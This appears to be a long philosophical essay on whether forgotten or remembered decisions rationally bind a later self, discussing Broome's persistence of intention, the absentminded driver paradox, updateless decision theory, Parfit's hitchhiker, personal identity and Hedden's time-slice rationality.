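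Larry still looks foolish, and Tenenbaum tries to explain why by changing the story. Larry now gets a phone call, mishears that his team has dropped him, and gives up football. A moment later he learns of his mistake and, without thinking further, decides to be a stay-at-home father. He had a good reason to give up his first intention, so he hasn't broken any rule about keeping it. But he seems about as foolish as before, which suggests that our reaction to the original story wasn't about such a rule.

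Tenenbaum suspects that we imagine Larry doing this again and again, at $200 a time. That would be irrational, but only because it would make him poor for no purpose. It doesn't follow that any single change of mind is irrational. In the same way, you shouldn't accept every drink at a party, but you don't have to refuse each one. He and Diana Raffman treat temptation similarly. One more second of surfing the web never stops you from finishing a memo, but surfing indefinitely does. So you need to stop at some acceptable point, though it doesn't have to be one you planned.

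Tenenbaum also argues that Larry's life as a father is no worse than the football career he gave up. This doesn't answer the whole complaint, because Larry could have been a father from the start and kept the $200. Tenenbaum can reply that this option is gone, but then his case depends on the claim that only the options still open matter.

His own account also gives the record some work to do. Larry has to avoid changing his mind too many times, so he needs to know how often he has done it already. If he forgot every change, each one would seem like the first. (His bank balance might warn him eventually.)

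### Memory as information and memory as commitment

In *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Grünbaum argues that remembering facts about one's options isn't enough to explain how people carry out long projects. He criticizes a family of models from neuroscience in which an agent always decides afresh what to do next, and memory helps it predict the rewards. He contrasts them with Bratman's view, in which memory also retains the intention itself and shields it from passing temptations.

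Grünbaum's test case is an unpleasant task due at the end of the week. People can put it off each day, at a growing risk that something will stop them from doing it at all, but they can also plan to do it early and then do it.

Suppose the task feels like a burden of 10 on the day you do it and 7.5 when you anticipate it from any earlier day, and each day of delay adds 1 for the extra risk. On Sunday, doing it on Monday looks best. But on Monday, doing it feels like 10 and leaving it until Tuesday feels like only 8.5, so you leave it. If you look only one day ahead, you make the same choice every day until Friday. If you can predict your own delays, you do it on Tuesday, because you can see that you would otherwise wait until Friday, which would bring the burden to 10.5. You do it on Monday only if Sunday's decision still binds you to some extent. Remembering more facts wouldn't help, because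 you already know everything relevant each morning.

Defenders of the models could say that people who act early didn't mind the task, learned to take the risk into account as a policy, or learned to treat a series of steps as a unit. Grünbaum argues that none of these explains how someone can act early when it would be easy to wait. The policy explanation seems the best of the three, since someone with a policy of doing unpleasant tasks early would behave much like someone with a firm intention. But she would also need to keep following the policy when an exception looks attractive.

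Even if Grünbaum is right that people rely on memory to keep their intentions, it doesn't follow that they are rationally required to keep them. Tenenbaum could accept that memory plays this role and still deny that losing an intention is irrational.

### Intentions that slip away

Del Corral quotes a principle from Broome's later book, *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), that bears directly on forgetting. Broome calls it Persistence of Intention. Put simply, if you intend to do something and no "cancelling event" happens in the meantime, rationality requires that you later either still intend to do it or consider whether to do it. Cancelling events include reconsidering the matter and coming to believe that you have already done it or that it is impossible.

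Under this principle, Abraham only has to start wondering about the sacrifice, not decide against it. Del Corral objects that considering a question suspends an intention without ending it. If someone interrupts you before you reach an answer, you haven't changed your mind. She would require you either to try to do what you intended or to decide not to.

Someone who loses an intention without a cancelling event has forgotten it, and Broome describes the principle as "just the requirement not to forget an intention". The principle therefore makes ordinary forgetting irrational. Del Corral imagines that you slip on your way to work, hit your head, and forget your decision to watch the last episode of *Breaking Bad* that night. She finds it absurd to call this irrational, because forgetting is something that happens to you. At most, rationality could require precautions, such as setting an alarm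 or writing a note.

Broome (2015), in *Replies*, says that she has misread him. He counts amnesia from a blow to the head as a cancelling event, so the requirement ends and you haven't violated it. He also says he isn't confident in the principle, which has to allow people to change their minds, but not too easily.

His reply leaves two rules for forgetting, and it is hard to say where the line between them falls. People also lose intentions because of a fever, a bad night's sleep or a busy morning. They don't choose to forget in any of these cases, so it isn't clear why a blow to the head should end the requirement when a busy morning doesn't.

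Tenenbaum has a separate argument against treating forgetting as irrational. Suppose you will face 50 forks on a long drive, all with equally good branches. Deciding at the wheel tires you, so you make all 50 decisions before you leave, knowing you will forget roughly 10 of them. If forgetting an intention were irrational, and we had reason to avoid irrationality, you would have some reason not to plan ahead. In a close case, that reason could make deciding at the wheel the better choice, which seems absurd. Broome is undecided about whether we always have a reason to be rational, so the argument doesn't fully refute him, but it makes it hard to see why anyone should worry about this kind of irrationality.

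The requirement seems to last only as long as the intention does, with any fault lying in the failure to take precautions against forgetting. One could instead treat forgetting as an excuse. This makes sense for promises, because someone who forgets a promise has still let another person down, even if nobody should blame her. It makes less sense for a private intention. At the fork, there is nothing to excuse, because you have let nobody down and taken a road that is just as good.

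Del Corral notes that, according to Broome, you can also forget an intention and still have it, because the dispositions that make it up can remain. Suppose Abraham wakes at the foot of the mountain with no memory of his resolution, and then finds it in his diary. If he had only forgotten the intention, the diary may remind him of it, and he has to carry it out or reconsider it. If a blow to the head destroyed the intention, he learns from the diary only what he once intended. He can adopt the intention again, but Broome's principle does not require him to, even if he is still the same person. The diary reads the same in both cases, so Abraham may not be able to tell which one he is in.

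## The view that the best plan made in advance settles the choice

Suppose Abraham wakes at the foot of the mountain with his diary but no memory of his resolution. If the best plan made in advance settles the choice, he has to work out which policy was best when judged from home and do what it assigns to someone in his position. He doesn't have to find out whether he still has his old intention.

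This view differs from resolute choice, in which you carry out a plan because you adopted it. Here, you should follow the plan that was best in advance, whether or not you adopted it. Someone who set out without a plan should therefore act just like someone who planned carefully, and someone who adopted a bad plan should drop it.

On this view, memory is only an input to the plan. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an agent that considers every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, calculates the expected utility of each, and picks the best. The agent then applies that mapping to whatever input it receives, including its memories. If it forgets which mapping was best, it can repeat the calculation, but it needs to know how the decision looked at the start, including any options it has since lost.

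Because Abraham's preferences are incomplete, he has to consider only policies that he could have been following when he walked to the mountain. Staying at home is an acceptable policy, and one version of it includes turning back if he ever finds himself at the mountain. If he could follow that version once he was there, he would end up with A-. The extra condition rules this out, and the only acceptable policy left ends in the sacrifice.

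### When planning ahead and choosing afresh agree

If an agent maximizes expected utility and has perfect recall, the best policy made in advance seldom differs from what it would choose on the spot. To see why, take any point X that the agent might reach. The value of a policy is

(the contribution of outcomes that bypass X) + (the probability of reaching X) × (the expected utility from X onwards).

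With perfect recall, what the agent does from X onwards normally affects only the last factor, so doing better from X onwards would improve the whole policy. The best policy is therefore already best at every point it has a chance of reaching.

For example, if the executive with the two-round project planned to finish it regardless of the news, her average gain would fall from half a unit to zero. She should therefore plan to stop after bad news, and she will still want to stop if it arrives.

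Forgetting can break this agreement. In a simplified version of an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, you see a fair coin land. After heads you can stop and take 2, or go on to a room. After tails you have to go on. In the room you no longer remember how the coin landed, and you choose between two envelopes. One contains 3 and the other is empty. The 3 is in the left envelope after heads and in the right one after tails.

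The best policy is to stop after heads and choose the right-hand envelope in the room, which averages 2.5. When you see heads, though, you would rather go on and choose the left-hand envelope. But that policy would also have you choose the left-hand envelope after tails, so it averages only 1.5.

Remembering your decision would help, even if you forgot the coin. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, compare this to an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell them whether to fire. If you can remember "left" or "right", you can get 3 every time. The best policy then changes because you have more information in the room, so your earlier decision doesn't need any authority of its own.

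### The absentminded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver is planning his trip home from a bar late at night. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, and if he passes both he has to spend the night at a motel. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

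```
bar
 |
first exit ---- leave ------> disastrous area (0)
 |
continue
 |
second exit --- leave ------> home (4)
 |
continue -------------------> motel (1)
```

The driver is absentminded, because he can't tell a decision point from an earlier one on the same path. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. No fixed rule will get him home, because he would have to act differently at two exits he can't tell apart.

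He can do better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. The driver has to randomize again at each exit, because a single coin toss at the bar could only give him a payoff of 0 or 1.

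John Isbell proved in 1957 that randomizing can beat every fixed policy only if the agent is absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof. Without absentmindedness, no path passes through the same information set twice, so the agent's expected payoff is a weighted average of what it would get from each action at any one information set, plus a constant. Giving all the weight to the best action can't lower that average, and the agent can do the same at every other information set. The driver may pass through his information set twice, so his payoff includes p² and can be highest when p is strictly between 0 and 1.

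To show the converse, take any problem with absentmindedness and suppose that only one path gives a reward, and that this path requires different actions at two points the agent can't tell apart. An agent with a fixed policy never follows that path, but one that randomizes sometimes will.

The driver does much worse by randomizing than he would by keeping a record. If he could make a pencil mark on the dashboard at the first exit, he would leave at the second and get 4. The mark would raise his expected payoff by 8/3, twice the most he can expect without it.

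### Reconsidering at the exit

The driver now reaches an exit and reconsiders his plan. Suppose first that he can't randomize, so he left the bar planning to continue. He will pass both exits, so he gives a probability of one half to this being the first. Leaving now seems to be worth 2 on average, compared with 1 for continuing. But if this reasoning is right, he would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first exit and he should continue, which brings him back to the plan he started with.

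The problem remains if he can randomize. On many trips with p = 2/3, he would reach the first exit every time and the second exit two thirds of the time. Three fifths of the exits he sees would be first exits, so he gives 0.6 to this being one. (There are rival rules for such beliefs, and Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, shows that the choice of rule affects the answer.)

If he now chooses a new value of p for the rest of the trip, his expected payoff is

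0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 is worth only 1.6, so he seems to have a good reason to change his plan.

But he would have the same reason at every exit, and a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits averages only 1. He also wouldn't be satisfied with 1/3 for long. Someone who uses that plan should give 0.75 to being at the first exit, and with that belief the best value of p is 1/2. Repeating the calculation eventually brings him to 4/9, the only plan he would never want to change. The plans compare as follows when judged from the bar:

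| Probability of continuing at each exit | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, the plan after one revision | 1 |
| 4/9, the plan he never wants to revise | 1.19 |
| 1/2, a coin toss at each exit | 1.25 |
| 2/3, the best plan | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 |

Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. The first is that once you have chosen an optimal plan, you don't need to recheck it unless your information or preferences change. The driver was certain he would reach an exit and still wants the same things, so he should keep to 2/3. The second is that you should always maximize your expected payoff given your present beliefs, which seems to lead to 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein call keeping to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

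One suspicious step is that the driver holds the figure of 0.6 fixed while he changes p, even though that figure came from the old plan. If he revises his plan at exits, he would have revised it at the first exit too, and would be less likely to have reached the second. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, standard decision theory assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first.

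Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, correct this step by letting the driver's belief vary with his plan, but they find that he should continue with probability 0.53, not 2/3. They argue that seeing an exit gives him new information, because it rules out that he has already left the highway, and that he can't rationally commit himself to 2/3 in advance. However, he knew at the bar that he would see an exit and what he would then believe. A driver who follows their advice averages about 1.28, slightly less than he would by following the plan.

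### Controlling only the present exit

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue that there is no paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, though he knows he would reason the same way at the other exit.

So the driver should hold his choice at the other exit at 2/3 and ask what to do now. If he is at the first exit and continues, he can expect (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 4) = 2. If he is at the second exit, he gets 1 by continuing and 4 by leaving. Continuing now with probability q is therefore worth

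0.6(2q) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6,

whatever q is. He can't gain by departing from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the same is true of every optimal policy, as long as the agent holds its other choices fixed in this way.

The plan's value has still risen from 4/3 at the bar to 1.6 at the exit, although nothing unexpected has happened. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and his colleagues explain a similar change with another example. A passenger has no control over a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, which he can't tell apart. Whenever he is offered a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits, he can buy it for $30.

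At the start, the car has a 1 in 4 chance of passing both exits, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the driver puts this chance at 1 in 3, so a ticket gains about $3.33 on average. The best advance plan is to refuse the ticket at the start and buy one at each exit, which is also what he will want to do when he gets there. His apparent change of mind is therefore part of the plan. Even judged from the start, buying at every exit gains $5 on average, because he buys a second ticket only if the car has already passed the first exit. *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, by Rabinowicz, likewise concludes that the driver's evaluation changes but that the danger of his abandoning the plan is only apparent.

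This is a good answer to the charge that the driver's plan defeats itself, but it doesn't give him much reason to follow the plan. If every value of q gives the same expected payoff of 1.6, he could just as well leave for certain, and a driver who did that at every exit would get 0. He needs something to break the tie, and the advance plan is the obvious candidate.

Holding the other choice fixed can also make a bad plan look acceptable. Suppose you press one of two buttons, forget which one, and then have to press one again. Pressing left twice is worth 1, pressing right twice is worth 2, and pressing one of each is worth nothing. If you assume that your other choice is left, you should press left now. You have to compare whole policies to rule out pressing left twice. Aumann and his colleagues accept that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage.

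Their answer also depends on randomizing. Suppose he can't randomize and must plan either to continue or to leave. If he plans to continue, he prefers to leave when he reaches an exit. If he plans to leave, he knows he is at the first exit, and would rather continue so that he can leave at the second. Neither plan passes the test, although continuing is clearly the better plan when he chooses at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version, and point out that people don't always have a way to randomize.

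Piccione and Rubinstein also question the assumption that the driver controls only his choice at the present exit. Aumann and his colleagues had dismissed control over the other exit as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what mysterious psychic process makes a driver treat changing his mind now as a one-off event rather than as evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They find it plausible that the driver treats his choice at the other exit as fixed, but see no compelling reason why he must.

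They imagine that the driver consults a computer program at each exit. The program calculates the rational probability of continuing, then offers to replace itself with another program that uses a different probability from then on. Suppose it recommends 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3. If the driver assumes that he turned down any earlier offer, accepting this one seems to be worth 1.8 and refusing it 1.6. Aumann's assumption doesn't apply here because the driver can control his later choice.

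The driver can still answer this by comparing policies. Always accepting the offer gives him 1 on average, and always refusing it gives him 4/3, so he should refuse. He can make this comparison without deciding which exit he is at or whether his other choice is fixed.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, generalizes this way of choosing. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives a string containing all its memories and sensory input and has to return an output. The algorithm considers every situation in which it might receive that string, and chooses the output that gives the best results across all of them. It doesn't first update its probabilities to reflect what it remembers or senses, so people came to call the approach updateless decision theory.

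The agent still responds to evidence. In one of Wei Dai's examples, an AI sees balls drawn one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, it states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better for more accurate probabilities. The best policy is to give the proportion of red balls left in the urn, so after one red ball it should answer 4/9. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule would give the same answer, so the record of past draws has its usual effect even though the first agent never revises a belief.

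This first version chose the best output separately for each input, a flaw that Wei Dai later corrected. *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), a reference page on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the flaw with a coin toss. The agent sees how the coin lands and asks for either $10 or $20. It receives the money only if a simulation shows that it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If the agent expects its simulated counterpart to ask for $10, it may also ask for $10, even though it would get $20 if both asked for that.

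The corrected version chooses a whole policy:

π* = the policy π that maximizes E(U | π),

where U is the agent's utility and E is its expected value, calculated with the probabilities it had before any observations. When it observes o, it does whatever π* assigns to o. Asking for $20 after both heads and tails is the best policy, so that is what it does. The absentminded driver's best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, and he can work this out at an exit as easily as at the bar.

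### Paying for a rescue already received

An agent with a perfect memory can also face a conflict between the best advance policy and the best choice on the spot. Decision theorists often use Parfit's hitchhiker, a case adapted from Derek Parfit. You are alone in the desert and will die unless someone drives you to town. A driver who is very good at reading people stops, but he will take you only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 when you get there. You have no money with you, and he has no way to make you pay later.

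Once you are in town, you are safe whether or not you pay, and if you choose afresh, you will keep the money. The driver can tell this while you are still in the desert, so he leaves you there. The earlier argument about perfect recall fails because your probability of reaching town depends on what you would do there.

Suppose being rescued is worth $1 million to you, and the driver predicts correctly 90% of the time. A policy of paying is worth 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100. A policy of not paying is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. Paying is the better policy as long as the driver's predictions are at least slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

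Resolute choice could also require you to pay if you resolved in the desert to do so, as it requires you to drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. But if you were unconscious when the driver found you, and he judged your character from letters in your bag, you would wake up in town having made no promise or plan. You would have no resolution to keep, but the best policy would still require anyone who wakes up in this situation to pay.

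The view can also require an agent to carry out a threat that leaves her worse off. In an example from the LessWrong page, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Suppose she would lose 10 from the theft and another 50 from retaliating. If Bob always steals from people who won't retaliate, but steals only 5% of the time from people who will, then she loses 3 on average if she is someone who retaliates and 10 if she isn't. On this view, she should therefore retaliate even after he has stolen. Under Gauthier's test, she could drop the threat at that point, just as you could drop the threat of a ruinous price war.

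### Serving situations the agent knows are not actual

Critics can reply that the hitchhiker has already left the desert. Refusing to pay won't send her back, and paying only benefits a version of her who is still waiting for a lift. Being someone who would pay may have been useful, but Parfit's story of the man who took a drug to resist a robber shows that useful dispositions can produce irrational acts.

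Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* takes this position on a similar case. You can see $1,000 in one box and $1 million in another. A reliable predictor put the million there only if it expected you to leave the smaller sum. Schwarz thinks you should take both boxes, because that guarantees you an extra $1,000. He accepts that most people who take both find only $1,000, while almost everyone who takes one gets $1 million. He is criticising a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, closely related to Wei Dai's, that judges a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent.

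How serious this objection is depends on where the policy's benefits go. The absentminded driver's policy covers two exits on the same road, and as far as he knows he could be at either. The hitchhiker knows where she is, but she has already benefited from being someone who pays, because she is alive. A defender can say that she is just paying for a policy that saved her.

In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid $100 after heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks you for $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, but you now know that neither you nor anyone else will receive the $10,000.

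Under Wei Dai's theory, you should pay. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) defends this by giving equal weight to the universe where the coin landed heads and the one where it landed tails, since your decision affects both. This explains how the calculation works, but it won't convince someone who cares only about what actually happens, because she has to regard the $100 as lost.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* presents these recommendations as a kind of cooperation with your past self, to make them more acceptable. Paying the mugger then resembles keeping a promise. But if this is why you should pay, the best advance policy no longer settles the choice by itself. You also need a reason to cooperate with the person you were before the toss, who can't do anything for you in return.

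### Planning from near-total ignorance

It also isn't obvious how far in advance the agent should plan. The bar is a natural starting point for the driver, as home is for Abraham. But an agent that starts planning after the predictor's coin has landed heads will refuse to pay, while one that plans from before the toss will pay. To benefit from every such arrangement, an agent would have to plan from before it had observed anything. Wei Dai suggests that the default range of possibilities should include all mathematical structures.

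No real agent could directly calculate the expected utility of every possible policy, as McAllister's procedure requires. An agent that has made only ten yes-or-no observations could have any of 1,024 possible records. If it has to assign one of two actions to each record, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits.

The agent also needs probabilities for mathematical facts it hasn't worked out yet, including facts about what its own algorithm will do. Wei Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies them, and says that building one is an open problem. The LessWrong page likewise describes this kind of uncertainty as not yet properly formalized.

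Most decisions don't require an agent to compare whole policies. If it has perfect recall and nobody is predicting it, it can handle each record separately, and ordinary updating will lead it to the best policy. It needs the comparison only when its memory fails or when its situation depends on what someone expected it to do. Even then it can use a small model, such as one with two exits and three payoffs.

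This makes the view usable, but someone still has to choose the point from which the agent plans. An agent that planned only from this morning would refuse to pay for being rescued yesterday. If it plans from earlier, it has to set aside some of what it has learned since, and the theory has no rule for how much it can set aside before its estimates become worthless. It also has to remember enough to reconstruct the earlier situation. The absentminded driver can forget his plan and every exit he has passed, but he has to remember how many exits there are and where each one leads.

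## Whether a decision binds a later self who does not remember it

Someone who remembers making a decision both made it and knows that she did. If the decision has any authority over her, that authority could depend on her having made it, on her knowing that she made it, or on both.

Two versions of the Abraham story separate being the same person from remembering the resolution. In the first, Abraham wakes at the foot of the mountain having forgotten his resolution, this time without a diary. In the second, a machine scans Abraham at home after he has made the resolution, destroys his body, and builds an exact copy of him at the mountain. The copy seems to remember the resolution, but it isn't obvious that he is the man who made it. The resolution binds the forgetful Abraham and perhaps not the copy if being the same person is what matters, but only the copy if memory is what matters.

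### Being the same person

John Locke argued, in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, that a person extends as far back as his consciousness of past actions. He used "person" as a term for assigning actions to people and holding them responsible. He thought someone who has permanently lost all memory of an action is the same man who did it but a different person. On this view, a forgotten decision belongs to someone else, and the later self has no more duty to carry it out than to carry out a stranger's.

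Thomas Reid pointed out in 1785 that Locke's memory test for personal identity leads to a contradiction. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy.

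Later philosophers in Locke's tradition avoid the contradiction by using chains of overlapping connections. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Derek Parfit (1982) defends the Complex View, on which being the same person over time consists only in continuities of memory, character, intention and the like, which depend on the body. On the rival Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond these continuities, and it holds either completely or not at all.

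In this paper, Parfit says that psychological connectedness comes in degrees and is usually weaker over longer periods. He treats psychological continuity as transitive, so it has no degrees, although people often summarise him as saying that it does. He compares the difference to being someone's relative. The birds outside his window are his relatives, since they share distant ancestors with him, but nobody would conclude that he should leave them as much money as his children. In the same way, the general is continuous with the boy but only weakly connected to him.

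Parfit argues against the view that a rational person must care equally about every part of his future. He says it isn't irrational to think an important relation less important when it holds to a lesser degree. His connections to himself in five years may be as close as his connections to himself in five minutes, but his connections to himself in fifty years will be weaker, so he can rationally care less about that time.

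His argument concerns the future, but one could also apply it to past decisions, so that a vow made fifty years ago might have less authority than one made last week. Forgetting a single decision would make little difference, though, because it removes only one of thousands of connections. The forgetful Abraham still has his faith, his character and his love for Isaac, so the resolution is nearly as much his own as if he remembered it.

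The Complex View also makes it matter less whether the copy is really Abraham. Parfit imagines dying while a replica lives on to finish his masterpiece and care for his children. Someone who believes in the further fact may find this little consolation, because the replica won't be the person who died. But if there is no further fact, the continuities may matter most, and the replica has them. Any authority that Abraham's resolution got from those continuities would carry over to his copy.

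Christine Korsgaard accepts much of this metaphysics but thinks it misses why a person has to be one agent. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she starts from the fact that you have only one body to act with. If you want to do two incompatible things, you have to settle the conflict, and in doing so you act as a single agent whatever is going on inside you. You also need this unity over time, because almost everything worth doing takes time. Someone who chooses a career, a friendship or even a trip to the shops already treats the person who will finish it as herself. Korsgaard concludes that an agent who exists only in the present is hardly an agent.

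Korsgaard's argument gives Abraham a good reason to think of himself, when he sets out, as the man who will arrive. It's less clear that the man who arrives has a reason to obey a resolution he has forgotten. He also has to act as a single agent from now on, but he can do that by making a new decision and carrying it out, and he can't organise his life around a plan he doesn't know he has. If he finds a diary in his bag that records the plan, the argument could give it weight, since he adopted the plan as a single agent, but without the diary the argument gives him no reason to follow the plan.

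### Time-slice rationality

The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that what rationality requires of you never depends on being the same person as someone in the past. A time-slice is a person as he or she is at one moment, and Hedden thinks that the requirements of rationality apply to time-slices. His view consists of two theses:

- Synchronicity: your attitudes at other times have no direct bearing on what attitudes you should have now.
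- Impartiality: when you work out what attitudes to have, your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's.

The obvious objection is that changing your mind all day seems irrational, whereas disagreeing with other people doesn't. Hedden imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics at every meal without learning anything new, and a conference in Frankfurt whose delegates hold a dozen different interpretations. He thinks the difference is that the delegates have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. Hedden also believes that a body of evidence makes only one state of belief rational, so Frank can't be rational at both breakfast and lunch. If the delegates shared all their evidence, they would have to agree too.

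The paper is about belief, and its explanation is harder to apply to choices. According to James Lenman's review, *Reasons without Humans* (2017), Hedden makes a similar claim about preferences in his later book. But if the one rational set of preferences contains a preferential gap, you may choose either option each time you are asked, so those preferences would not stop a fickle Abraham from walking to the mountain and back.

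Hedden's first argument for the two theses comes from puzzle cases about identity. In one, a teletransporter in New York vaporises the body of a woman called Pre and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre has become Lefty, Righty, both or neither. But if Lefty then learns something new, we can work out what she ought to believe from her evidence without settling whether she is Pre. Hedden concludes that the requirements of rationality don't refer to identity.

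One could replace identity with Parfit's psychological relations, which clearly hold between Pre and both duplicates. Hedden objects that these relations come in degrees, and it is hard to see how a precise rule could make the authority of an earlier self's beliefs vary with the degree. He also asks why such a relation should affect what you ought to believe when it isn't evidence about the question.

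The same case applies to decisions. Suppose Pre resolved to become a vegetarian just before she entered the machine. Both duplicates seem to remember this, and it would be strange if Lefty had to settle whether she is Pre before she could treat the resolution as her own. But this shows only that identity isn't needed for a resolution to have authority. Someone who thinks that remembered resolutions have authority can say that this one has authority over both women.

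His second argument would rule out forgotten decisions directly. Being rational, Hedden says, means believing and behaving sensibly given your perspective on the world, and your perspective consists of your present mental state. Most people who hold this kind of view, which philosophers call internalism, already accept that a fact about the outside world can't make you irrational if it has no effect on your mind. Hedden thinks they should say the same about facts concerning your own past. (He uses the argument mainly against the standard rule for updating beliefs, which he thinks goes wrong when people lose their memories.)

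If he is right, the forgetful Abraham is in the same position as an Abraham who never resolved anything, as long as their present mental states are the same. But the argument doesn't show that a remembered decision has no authority. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Ryan Doody (2019) distinguishes the rule "follow through on the plans you made yesterday" from the rule "follow through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday". The second rule is compatible with Synchronicity because it depends only on your present beliefs.

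Impartiality, the second thesis, implies that a past decision doesn't bind you just because you made it. In a summary of his book, Hedden denies a special role even to your beliefs about how you were at other times. A plan in your own diary should therefore count for as much as an equally well-informed plan in someone else's. You may learn from it, as the executive learned from her files, without having to follow it. The argument from internalism doesn't support Impartiality, which therefore has to rest on the puzzle cases.

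### Judging one decision at a time

Hedden's view of action also changes what can count as a mistake. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) sets three conditions on what your options are at a given moment: you must be able to take the option, you must believe that you can and that it is completely under your control, and your options must depend only on your present beliefs and desires.

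Suppose two hikers with identical beliefs and desires arrive at a flooded creek. One could get across and the other couldn't, but neither can tell. It would be odd to say that the first ought to cross and the second ought to go home, when everything looks the same to both. Hedden concludes that your options are the decisions you can make now, so they include deciding to cross the creek but not crossing it.

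A sequence of choices spread over several days therefore isn't an option either. You can decide today on a whole sequence, and that decision may be rational or irrational, but rationality doesn't assess the sequence itself. His example for preferential gaps, "Scuba or Safari", has the same structure as Abraham's story:

1. One box contains a ticket for a diving trip to Australia, and another contains a ticket for a safari in Botswana. You have a gap between the trips, and $50 wouldn't settle it.
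2. You choose which box gets an extra $50, and you put the money with the diving ticket.
3. You then choose a box, and take the safari.

You could have had both the safari and the $50. But you had no preference about where to put the money, or between the boxes afterwards, so Hedden concludes that neither decision was irrational. Like Yan, he compares the case to a prisoner's dilemma, with your earlier and later selves as the two players.

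A decision can still bind a later self causally. Hedden adapts Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who will inherit $100,000 at 60. He is now a young leftist, and can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be a conservative, and will want to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At both ages he would rather keep all the money than make two donations that cancel each other out.

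If the young man believes that he will later do whatever he now decides, he should decide to give to the left now and nothing to the right at 60. Signing the contract while leaving the later question open would be irrational. If he decides to give nothing to the right but reopens the question at 60 and gives to the right after all, Hedden thinks that he was rational both times, and that his only error was falsely believing he would stick to his decision.

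On this view, it makes no difference whether the older man has forgotten his decision or remembers it and changes his mind. Lenman reports that Hedden compares having stable intentions to having a good memory. Both are useful, and lacking either is unfortunate but not irrational. This view is simpler than Broome's principle about forgotten intentions, which requires separating innocent lapses from faulty ones. But it also implies that an Abraham who remembers everything and turns back on a whim is not irrational.

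Doody tries to explain why such behaviour looks irrational even if Hedden is right. He compares two game shows. In the first, you put a $50 voucher with a beach holiday, moments later come to prefer skiing, and take the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the second, you slightly prefer a ranch holiday to a cruise and know there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch holiday is in box B. You put the voucher in box B, learn that the ranch holiday is in box A, and take box A. You lose the voucher both times, but only the first loss looks foolish.

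Doody explains this by suggesting that people want to be able to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. In the first game you could have taken the beach holiday and looked like someone who knows what she wants, whereas in the second nothing you did could have hidden your bad luck. Wanting a good story is a present desire, so a rule about present desires can explain why you should have stuck with the beach.

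This account makes the pull of a past decision depend heavily on who remembers it. If you and everyone else had forgotten where the voucher went in, there would be no embarrassing story to avoid. If you alone had forgotten, others could still tell the story, and you would have a reason to act consistently once you learned they were watching. The account plausibly explains why people feel pressure to stick to their choices, but it would leave an agent who doesn't care about such stories free to ignore its past decisions.

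White (2017) defends the more demanding view that we should judge the choices of the self-torturer, who earns money each time he turns up his device, by the plan or plans he could reasonably have adopted at the outset, whether or not he adopted any. Under the right conditions, a person's past choices then constrain his present ones in their own right. A self-torturer who has forgotten his plan to stop at 50 is no freer to continue, because White does not judge him by the plan he actually made. The self-torturer does need to know where he started and how far he has come, but he can read that off the dial.

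### Rules for things that take time

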